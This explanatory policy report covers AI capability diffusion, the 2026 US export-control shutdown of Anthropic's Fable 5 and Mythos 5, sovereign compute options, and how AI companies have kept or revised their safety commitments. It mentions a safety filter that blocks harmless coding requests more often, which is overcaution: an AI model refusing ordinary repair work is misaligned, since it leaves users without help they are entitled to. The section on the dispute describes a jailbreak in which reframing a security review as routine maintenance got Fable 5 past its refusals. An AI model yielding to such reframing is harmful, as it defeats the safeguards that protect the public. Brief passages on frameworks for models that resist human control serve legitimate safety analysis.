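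Users can also improve a weaker model's results by letting it use more tokens. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A lab that measures its lead by comparing models under equal conditions may therefore overestimate it.

Theft would end a head start at once. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at half a byte each would fit into 1.4 terabytes, less than many portable drives hold. Running the model would be harder, because the weights alone would fill the memory of about 18 H100s. But a criminal group could rent that many, and hardware requirements fall quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American think tank, listed 38 ways to steal weights. Anthropic can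 cut off someone who gets into Mythos through a vendor, but it couldn't do anything about a stolen copy.

Most people who use open-weight models have ordinary reasons. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record. We can't tell from such examples what share of companies use these models, but the price difference makes wide use plausible. A long run on UK AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

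The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open-weight alternatives. Those would reduce dependence on China, but they wouldn't keep a dangerous ability away from criminals, who could download the American models too.

### Limiting spread or preparing for it

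Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, thinks governments can't keep a dangerous AI ability away from criminals for long. Her essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* replies to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed keeping such abilities from criminals by tracking chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models.

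Her reason, which also limits what chip controls can do, is that a fixed level of ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, keeps getting cheaper to reach, until anyone with a good graphics card can reach it. A government trying to stop all of them would have to watch more and more people and would still miss some. She compares this to a world in which bombs needed less and less uranium, until the traces in soil made anyone with a large plot of land a suspect.

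Toner would treat the months between the first model with a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widespread as an "adaptation buffer", when society knows what is coming and can prepare. Governments could use this time to help power companies and hospitals rework their security, to screen orders for synthetic DNA, or to stockpile protective equipment. Labs can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while, which she supports, and by predicting dangerous abilities earlier.

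Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, are more worried about what governments would do to prolong the delay. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that restrictions provide a delay of a few months at most while open-weight models are so close behind. To gain more time, a government would need to license models, restrict open release and perhaps control which research people may publish. It would then face the same demands with the next powerful technology.

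They recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks from any source. Their main precedent is automated tools such as fuzzers, which find flaws by feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs. These tools have been better than people at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders still gained more from them than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems.

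This precedent applies better to finding flaws than to Mythos's new ability to exploit them. A fuzzer can find an input that crashes a program, but someone with rare skills usually has to turn the crash into a working attack. Mythos can do much of that work too, so attackers may gain more from it than they did from fuzzers.

Another reply is that defenders move too slowly. War on the Rocks argues that even the most aggressive investment in defensive AI won't close the gap between attack and defence soon. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI, who says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, takes the opposite view. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, and he thinks the systems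 that stopped that attack could fend off millions more. But Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than a typical hospital, so its success doesn't answer Papadatos's objection.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that restricting access may help in the short run. They also concede that the US government is bad at the patient coordination that resilience requires, which is one reason restrictions on a few companies look attractive. Unless that changes, little may get done during a delay. Toner admits that her approach could also fail if the buffer is very short or several new dangers arrive at once. She doesn't apply it to the risk that people lose control of AI.

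All three therefore accept short delays and want more preparation. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues also present preparation as a complement to limits on spread in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), and argue that such limits become less feasible as more developers can build advanced models. The remaining dispute is whether governments should try to hold an ability back for years.

Whether and how to release a model probably depends on the kind of danger it poses. Just Security notes that the Glasswing approach suits hacking unusually well, because a model that finds flaws can also help to fix them. Preparing for biological attacks takes longer, since nobody can protect people against a new virus in two weeks, so each month of delay is more valuable. Delay is also more valuable if somebody has a plan and a budget for using the time.

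### Where labs misjudged their own decisions

Anthropic seems to have overestimated its lead in April, but so did others. A report from that month put OpenAI about six months behind, according to CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point*. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said open-weight models would need about six months to catch up in finding bugs. By late June, two security companies had evaluated GLM-5.2 and found it as good as leading American models at finding flaws, although CAISI judged it well behind the strongest closed models in hacking overall. Forecasts of hacking ability went wrong partly because skill at finding flaws spread faster than skill at exploiting them. A lab that plans to delay a release should forecast the two skills separately.

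In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and said they might release them without safeguards. That forecast can still come true, and the open-weight trend suggests it is about right.

Labs can also underestimate the effect of publishing a model's weights, reasoning that a similar model will be available soon anyway. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, it was the most capable open-weight hacking model that UK AISI and CAISI had tested, so the release brought forward when anyone could run such a capable model without safeguards. Moonshot could have waited a few weeks and warned the makers of vulnerable software first. It would have lost some publicity but could still have published the same weights afterwards.

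## Withdrawing a model by government order, and what dependent countries can do

A government with power over a lab can make it switch off a closed model even after release. The United States first used export law to do this in June 2026.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strictest filters the company had used. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was available only to a small group of partners, for finding and fixing software flaws. American and British government testers had examined Fable 5 before its release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government had approved the launch, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted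 to foreign military intelligence*.

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

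Anthropic's staff then met officials almost every day. Thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes reports that Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption for British people and companies, and that the administration refused. The administration eased the restrictions in two steps.

| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to selected partners | Released to the public |
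| 12 June | Shut off for everyone | Shut off for everyone |
| 26 June | No licence needed for listed organisations and their foreign employees, or for Anthropic's foreign employees | Still restricted |
| 30 June | Licence requirement withdrawn | Licence requirement withdrawn |
| 1 July | Access restored, with talks continuing about more partners | Available again worldwide |

In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter of 30 June removed the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts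 export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions, DW reported.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the disputed technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

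### The law behind the order

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control goods, software and technology that leave the country. The deemed-export rule also treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. If a firm in California shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, it needs the same permission as if it had sent them to India. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreigners under the rule.

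An "is-informed" letter skips the draft and comment period that agencies often allow before a new rule takes effect. It immediately binds the company that receives it, and the department can keep it secret. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never used one against every foreigner in the world.

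Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. This second power is a much better fit for concerns about Chinese spying than for a ban on Canadian programmers.

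The strength of the government's legal case depends on what it was controlling. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities.

| What the control covers | Whom it would affect | How firm the authority is |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Foreign employees who handle the weights, and anyone abroad who would receive a copy | Firmest, because the weights are the technology itself |
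| Dangerous outputs, such as working attack code | Foreign users who receive them | Arguable, if an output is information needed to make or use a controlled item |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Weakest, because using software over the internet has not normally counted as an export |

A control on the weights would barely have affected the public, since the weights never leave the servers. But it would have hurt Anthropic, because some of the researchers who could fix a safeguard are foreign nationals.

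A control on outputs could reach customers abroad, but the department would have to specify which outputs it meant and which controlled items those outputs helped someone make or use. Lutnick named the two models and required a licence for any access to them, without specifying either the outputs or the items.

That is the hardest position to defend. Fable 5 users send it questions and get answers, but never see the weights or source code. The department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that this kind of remote use was not an export, and those opinions are still on its website. In 2016 it added that potential access to a technology isn't a release of it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore considers it a stretch to treat a model's answer as a release of the model.

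The government's best reply is that access to a model's answers may eventually transfer some of the technology through distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay points to a close parallel in the rules for ordinary software. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished programs, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from one to its source code. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make access to a program an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

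Rozenshtein still finds the legal framework plausible on its face. He thinks the government could try to justify a complete ban as a precaution if it showed that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop dangerous outputs. The case would then depend on technical facts the two sides dispute.

No court has ruled on the government's legal theory. Legion, an American legal-software company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June but withdrew the case after the government backed down (Sawicki 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Anthropic never sued, although thezvi thought it would plausibly have won. A company that is preparing to go public and faces criminal penalties has strong reasons to obey first. The government can therefore get what it wants with a doubtful legal theory, as long as it settles before a judge rules.

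### What the government and Anthropic say happened

Both sides agree that the dispute began with a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and competes with it. The researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to do security work that its filters should have blocked.

David Sacks, by then no longer the White House's AI adviser, gave the administration's account. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" had shown officials how to get past the model's safeguards, and that the result was serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. In his account, Anthropic put its product ahead of safety by refusing officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and they then used export controls as a last resort.

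Officials also complained that Anthropic had released Fable 5 without waiting for the review process in Executive Order 14409, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. The complaint is weak because the process was voluntary and agencies had not yet set it up.

Anthropic denies that it refused a genuine request. According to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, the company says officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details. Anthropic described the flaws Fable 5 had found as minor and already known. In later tests, several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written a demonstration of how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

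Anthropic gave the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but helped when they presented the task as ordinary maintenance. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. She considers this normal defensive work and says that no developer could remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

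Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer, so she was not neutral, but her account is specific and the government has published nothing to contradict it. More than 100 security experts and technology executives eventually signed a letter against the controls, though most had not seen the report. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

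A defender of the order could reply that a failed safeguard matters even if the first person to get past it does nothing harmful, because someone else might use the same technique for something worse. thezvi suggests that a fair test would be to take real software with a flaw that only Mythos had been able to find and exploit, and see whether the technique lets Fable 5 do so when weaker models can't. Neither side has published such a test. The public evidence favours Anthropic's view of the danger, but it doesn't settle whether the company was slow to cooperate.

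Even if both sides agreed on the facts, they might disagree about when to restrict a model. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) contrasts two standards. Under the first, which Anthropic's defence relies on, the government asks whether a model gives an adversary something it couldn't get elsewhere. Under the second, a dangerous ability is reason enough to act, even if others already offer it. Supporters of this stricter standard can argue that a government can't take an ability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

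The stricter standard is also easier to apply, because officials don't need to know what every other model can do. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that could qualify. By this standard, the government should have restricted GPT-5.5 and other American models too, and it did not. Some observers suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic, which had refused earlier in the year to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

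### How well the order worked

The order took effect within hours because only one American company had to obey it.

The order was poorly targeted, because the dispute was about Fable 5's safeguards but Lutnick also cut off Mythos 5, whose users were vetted defenders. According to thezvi, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials wanted the whole model taken down. If so, the rule about foreigners was a way to force a shutdown that export law does not directly allow. That method works only while labs can't tell which users are foreign, because a lab that checked nationality could obey a similar order and keep serving Americans.

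The effect depends on what the government wanted to achieve:

- **Keeping an ability from foreign spies.** If Anthropic's tests are right, the order achieved almost nothing, since even a Chinese model that Lutnick couldn't restrict offered the same help. Moussouris wrote in July that the shutdown had inconvenienced Chinese developers who were distilling American models, but had not slowed them down.
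- **Closing the gap in the safeguards.** Anthropic built the new filter in about two weeks. It might have done so without a shutdown, but the order made it urgent.
- **Gaining influence over future releases.** This was probably the order's biggest success. Anthropic agreed to closer cooperation, and on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners approved by the government, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported.

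The shutdown left defenders without Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, while attackers could still use other models. Even now, the new filter sometimes blocks people who are only trying to repair their own software. Sam Altman, whose company had cooperated, objected to "the government picking the customers".

Allied governments learned that testing a model before release gave them no say over whether they could keep using it. A week before Washington ordered an American company to cut off its allies' access to a model they depended on, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes the memorandum's demand that no company be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend.

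### What the shutdown showed other countries

Woodward and Rogoyski identify several ways this dependence differs from ordinary trouble with a supplier. A government can withdraw a model faster than any customer can replace it. It can then restore access selectively and ask for something in return, such as limits on cooperation with China. Attackers can keep using open-weight models, or closed ones through false accounts, so a country may lose a defensive tool while attackers lose little.

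Buying the same model from several cloud companies doesn't protect a country against a withdrawal order. In June, customers of different cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the order applied to Anthropic and therefore to every route to its models.

Still, the June episode is strong evidence of what Washington can do, but much weaker evidence of how much harm a long shutdown would cause. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and customers could return to the older models they had used the week before. Legion told the court that the harm to it was "existential", but few organisations can have come to depend on the product so quickly. Allies that were already using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems had more to lose.

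A future order could be worse for foreigners. In June, American businesses also lost access, so they had good reason to complain. If labs find a way to check users' nationality, the US government could cut off other countries with much less harm to its own voters.

### Why most countries can't train their own

All 50 top-ranked models come from the United States and China. A cluster of 100,000 chips, a typical size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer uses about 5 megawatts.

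A smaller country could wait for costs to fall. Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, so the cost of matching an existing model falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year, even if chips don't improve. Suppose that a frontier model costs $500 million to train today and a country can spend $50 million. It would have to wait

log(10) ÷ log(2.8) ≈ 2.2 years

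before it could afford an equivalent. The cost of a frontier training run has grown by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year, depending on the period. If that continued, the leaders would by then spend about 7 to 16 times as much on each new model. Cheaper chips would shorten the wait, but a lack of experienced researchers would lengthen it.

Much richer programmes also remain dependent on other countries. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024 and produced its own open-weight models, Falcon. It still relies on American chips, and it accepted limits on its work with China to get them. The European Union hopes to raise €200 billion, partly for four or five centres with about 100,000 processors each, but it will import the processors. SpaceXAI already has about 550,000 in a single cluster. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index from CNAS, a Washington think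 tank, in which about 70% of national AI projects involve a foreign partner, usually an American one.

### What they can control

A country can run models that it couldn't have trained. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate the rough cost of the main options.

| Option | What the country gets | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing centres at home that run open-weight or licensed models | A service for government and critical infrastructure that a foreign lab can't switch off, if the weights are stored locally | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
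| National versions of open-weight models | Better performance in local languages and on local needs | Under $10 million per model |
| Testing and training of specialists | The ability to judge and adapt other people's models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Legal control of data | Power to inspect AI systems and decide where sensitive data goes | Modest, mostly for lawyers and officials |

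#### Keeping a fallback

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that important organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and keep an open-weight model in reserve. These organisations should store the weights themselves, because a foreign website that hosts a model can also cut them off. They should regularly practise switching over, so that losing the main supplier makes their work slower or worse but doesn't stop it.

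The weights are useless without enough chips. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on groups of at least 64 chips. At $27,000 each, the price Chinese firms agreed to pay for Nvidia's H200, 64 chips would cost about $1.7 million, not counting buildings, networking and electricity. Almost any government could afford one such group. Serving a whole health system or civil service would take many such groups, so the estimate in the table is in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

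A fallback model may be good enough for much defensive work, such as sorting security alerts or deciding which repairs to make first, but it is less reliable against an attacker with a newer model. Users must also trust weights from a foreign developer, often a Chinese one, so a government needs people who can test the weights.

Access to future open-weight models isn't certain either. In July, after reports that Washington might restrict Chinese ones, a group of technology companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta publicly defended open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. That same week, OpenAI and Anthropic were making the opposite case about Chinese models to officials. An American restriction wouldn't erase copies already stored abroad, but it could pressure allies to stop using them.

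#### Bargaining for access

Governments can also ask for guarantees: published reasons for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies, and compensation if the supplier breaks its promise. Some can offer something in return. The Netherlands has ASML, without which American equipment controls would fail, and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. American labs also get a growing share of their income from foreign customers. A country has a better chance if it negotiates before it needs help. When Starmer asked for an exemption in the middle of the crisis, Washington refused, even though Britain is one of its closest allies.

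#### Pooling resources

Small states can share computing centres and staff. Examples include the EU's planned centres and a supercomputer in India with Emirati money and American chips. Sharing cuts each member's costs but also makes it dependent on new partners who could withhold access. Members would need to agree in advance who gets priority in an emergency, since they might all lose their American models on the same day.

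Britain has chosen most of these options. It plans to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030 for £2 billion, and British firms are building an open-weight model on Isambard-AI. It also has UK AISI to test other countries' models, but none of these measures gives it a right to keep using American models.

### Objections to the strategy

Export controls on models may fail slowly, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, who are answering the objection that such controls will fail anyway, as those on encryption did in the 1990s. A country that spends a year without the best models suffers during that year, even if an equivalent then becomes available.

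Another possibility is that AI's hacking ability will level off, so that older models are enough for defence. In August the paper called it unwise to count on this, even though it could still cite a British government evaluation from March in which no public model completed a simulated attack. The case for a plateau has since weakened, because GPT-6.2 Astra took control of UK AISI's hardest network in every run.

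Critics may also say that what happened in June was a one-off, but the paper argues that governments tend to reuse a tool once it has worked. The White House's brief attempt in September to keep new models from British testers is some evidence for this.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to negotiate for guarantees against a cutoff, yet they conclude that such assurances are never fully credible, and they don't resolve this conflict. They recall that Europe built Galileo, its own satellite navigation system, because it couldn't fully trust the United States to keep GPS available in a crisis. A guarantee could still make a cutoff more politically damaging and give customers some notice, but a hospital shouldn't rely on one as its only protection.

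Their fallback also depends on American hardware. A country that runs Kimi K3 at home can't lose it to an Anthropic shutdown, but it probably uses Nvidia chips and will need new ones within a few years. It is still better off, because Washington can't remotely switch off installed chips. A ban on new chips would take years to do the damage a model shutdown does in an evening, which leaves time to negotiate or find another supplier.

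The authors also don't say how much a poor country should spend on any of this. They argue that a pound spent on basic security almost certainly protects more than a pound spent on training a model, but they don't compare basic security with their own, cheaper proposals. A country whose hospitals still run unpatched software with default passwords should probably fix those systems before it funds a national computing centre. The fixes would protect the hospitals whichever models attackers use, and no foreign government could withdraw them.

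## Voluntary commitments by AI companies

Unlike a withdrawal order, a voluntary pledge binds a lab only as firmly as the lab chooses. But a pledge requires no legislation, and it can cover matters that few laws address, such as how staff use a model before anyone outside the lab knows it exists.

### How to judge a pledge

Five questions help to separate a pledge that constrains a company from one that only describes its good intentions.

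1. Is the act specific enough for two strangers to agree on whether the company has done it?
2. Is there a date, or an event that has to wait until the company has acted?
3. Can an outsider check?
4. What happens if the company breaks the pledge?
5. Can the company rewrite it alone?

Few clauses do well on all five. One of the stronger ones, in the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, let the company "deploy or store a model" only if the model's abilities were well short of the policy's danger thresholds, or if Anthropic had put in place a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, and tested the model again. A much weaker clause is in the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. They agreed to meet to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases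 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

| Question | Anthropic's 2025 clause | The accord's clause on standards |
|---|---|---|
| Specific act? | Mostly, though the company judged what counted as well short of a threshold | No |
| Date or event? | Yes, before the company deployed or stored the model | No |
| Can outsiders check? | In part, since they could see a release but not the tests or a stored model | They could confirm a meeting, if somebody announced it |
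| Consequence of a breach? | Stricter limits that the company imposed on itself, but no outside penalty | None |
| Can the company rewrite it alone? | Yes | Not the text, but any company can stop taking part |

Anthropic's clause did well on the first two questions and badly on the last. The company replaced the policy nine months later.

A pledge's effect also depends on which models it covers. In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House on safety testing, security and openness. As *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) points out, these covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. A company that was behind could have released its best model yet without the pledge applying. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced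 model.

### What companies did about earlier pledges

The same study is the most careful attempt to find out whether companies kept the 2023 commitments. It turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and scored each of the 16 companies (Apple had joined in 2024) on public evidence that it was doing what it had promised. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

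A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence of the promised security. A company might protect its weights well but say little about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. High scores can overstate what a company does, because it can publish a sensible procedure and then fail to follow it. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that month that a filter meant to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. A score based on the company's public documents during that time would have given it credit for the filter.

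Even when companies kept their promises, the promises may not have changed what they did. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* noted that companies might have done much of the promised work without the White House. Testing a model for dangerous abilities, for example, also protects a company's reputation.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. Each framework was to set out what level of risk would be intolerable and how the company would stay below it. Twelve of the 20 had published one by the end of 2025. xAI had only a draft by the deadline. It promised a final version within three months but took six. The delay was easy to spot because the companies had promised a specific document by a specific date.

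Companies met the literal terms of the Seoul promise by publishing frameworks, but the frameworks often lacked substance. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Most companies set no numerical limit on the risk they would accept and didn't say which model abilities would make them pause development.

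The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades companies' actual practice more broadly. For its AI Safety Index of December 2025, independent experts assigned grades based on public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or lower. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems more capable than people. The institute has a cause to promote and the grades rest on judgement, so the ranking is more informative than any single grade. The index is also a year old, and companies' practices may have changed since.

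All three assessments depend mainly on what companies choose to reveal. They are good at detecting a missing document but can't show whether staff ignored a procedure under pressure, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

### Company safety frameworks and how labs have changed them

A safety framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and specifies the protections a company must have in place if its model reaches them. Anthropic calls these "if-then" commitments. They are attractive because a company can promise costly measures before it needs them, and rivals and customers can see the promise.

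Under the March 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic would strengthen its security before releasing a model if tests found that the model could help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical or biological weapons, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. It would respond similarly to a model that could fully replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher or speed up AI development too much. OpenAI's framework has two levels. Models with "High" abilities need safeguards before release, and those with "Critical" abilities also need them during development.

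Labs wrote these documents themselves and have revised them often.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stopped tracking mass persuasion as a severe risk, and allowed itself to loosen safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without them |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Released its first model under ASL-3 without having met an early promise about the next level |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation and more on models that might resist human control |
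| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause if safeguards fell behind, and added published goals |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Defined its threshold for AI-assisted research more clearly |

Not all of these changes weakened the frameworks. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover risks that few people had taken seriously two years earlier, and any framework would soon be out of date if it couldn't be changed. But a company can change its framework without outside approval, and readers can easily miss a change if they don't compare versions.

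In 2023 Anthropic promised to define each AI Safety Level (ASL), including the tests that would warn that a model was approaching it, by the time its models reached the level below. When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, it had not published those tests for ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company's main list of policy changes didn't mention dropping the promise, although a marked-up document linked from the same page did. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one set capability thresholds for ASL-4, which was true but less than it had promised.

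#### If a rival moves first

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the overall danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar exception in a footnote, and Google DeepMind has said that its adoption of its own measures may depend on whether others adopt them too.

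The reasoning is that if a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere without safeguards, one more company's filters protect almost nobody. This substitution argument holds for some dangers but not others. A rival's careless release makes OpenAI's filters against a given kind of misuse less useful, but it doesn't make OpenAI's weights less worth stealing or its agents less likely to break into somebody's servers. It is therefore a poor reason to relax security or monitoring inside the company.

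Such clauses also let the least careful lab near the frontier affect everyone else's safeguards, even if that lab never promised anything. Without such a clause, though, a company under pressure might drop its pledge. OpenAI's requirement to announce an adjustment gives outsiders something to check and time to object.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy removed the commitment to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes this as the one commitment that truly bound the company. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new text separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

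Kaplan's argument is sound but incomplete. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next training run without waiting for any rival, and it had already held back Mythos for months. The company could evidently restrain itself alone. But it no longer wanted to say in advance when it would do so, so outsiders could no longer tell whether it had stopped when it should have.

Anthropic has replaced its old promise with a published roadmap of safety goals, and it reports on its progress. In April it said it had met two of the goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how keeping data for longer could improve its safeguards. Both may be useful, but neither is hard to achieve, and nobody outside the company can read the internal report.

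### Anthropic's threshold in autumn 2026

One threshold in Anthropic's policy covers AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, which would leave everyone less time to prepare for each new model. This threshold is the hardest for outsiders to check because the evidence is in the company's own research records.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 concluded that the danger from automated research was low. In May, METR, the evaluator that tracks time horizons, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The company had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. METR also objected that the argument overlooked that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it alone.

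In August, Anthropic published a second, 186-page report. The company still rated the risk as low, but was less confident because its best tests had become too easy for the models. Claude was by then writing a large majority of the company's code, but Anthropic did not believe that AI had doubled the pace of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

#### What METR found

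Anthropic then gave METR far more access than it had given any evaluator before. Over about 11 weeks, METR's researchers studied test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency, staff surveys and internal documents, and they interviewed about 15 employees. METR accepts no payment for such work, although labs give it free use of their models.

METR's report of 5 November estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR as saying it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index combining many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

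METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster, so the current acceleration had another cause. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, mainly by assisting people rather than working alone. In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated that they were working at about 12 times their normal productivity on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If they were right, most of the extra work wasn't producing better models. METR called such reports hard to interpret.

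These figures put Anthropic very near its threshold but don't show whether it had crossed it. If AI caused between half and all of the increase from 1 to 1.9, and the causes add up, AI alone had raised the pace to between about 1.5 and 1.9 times the old rate. The top of that range is just short of a doubling, but the confidence interval extends well past it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the evidence that the company had probably already crossed the threshold.

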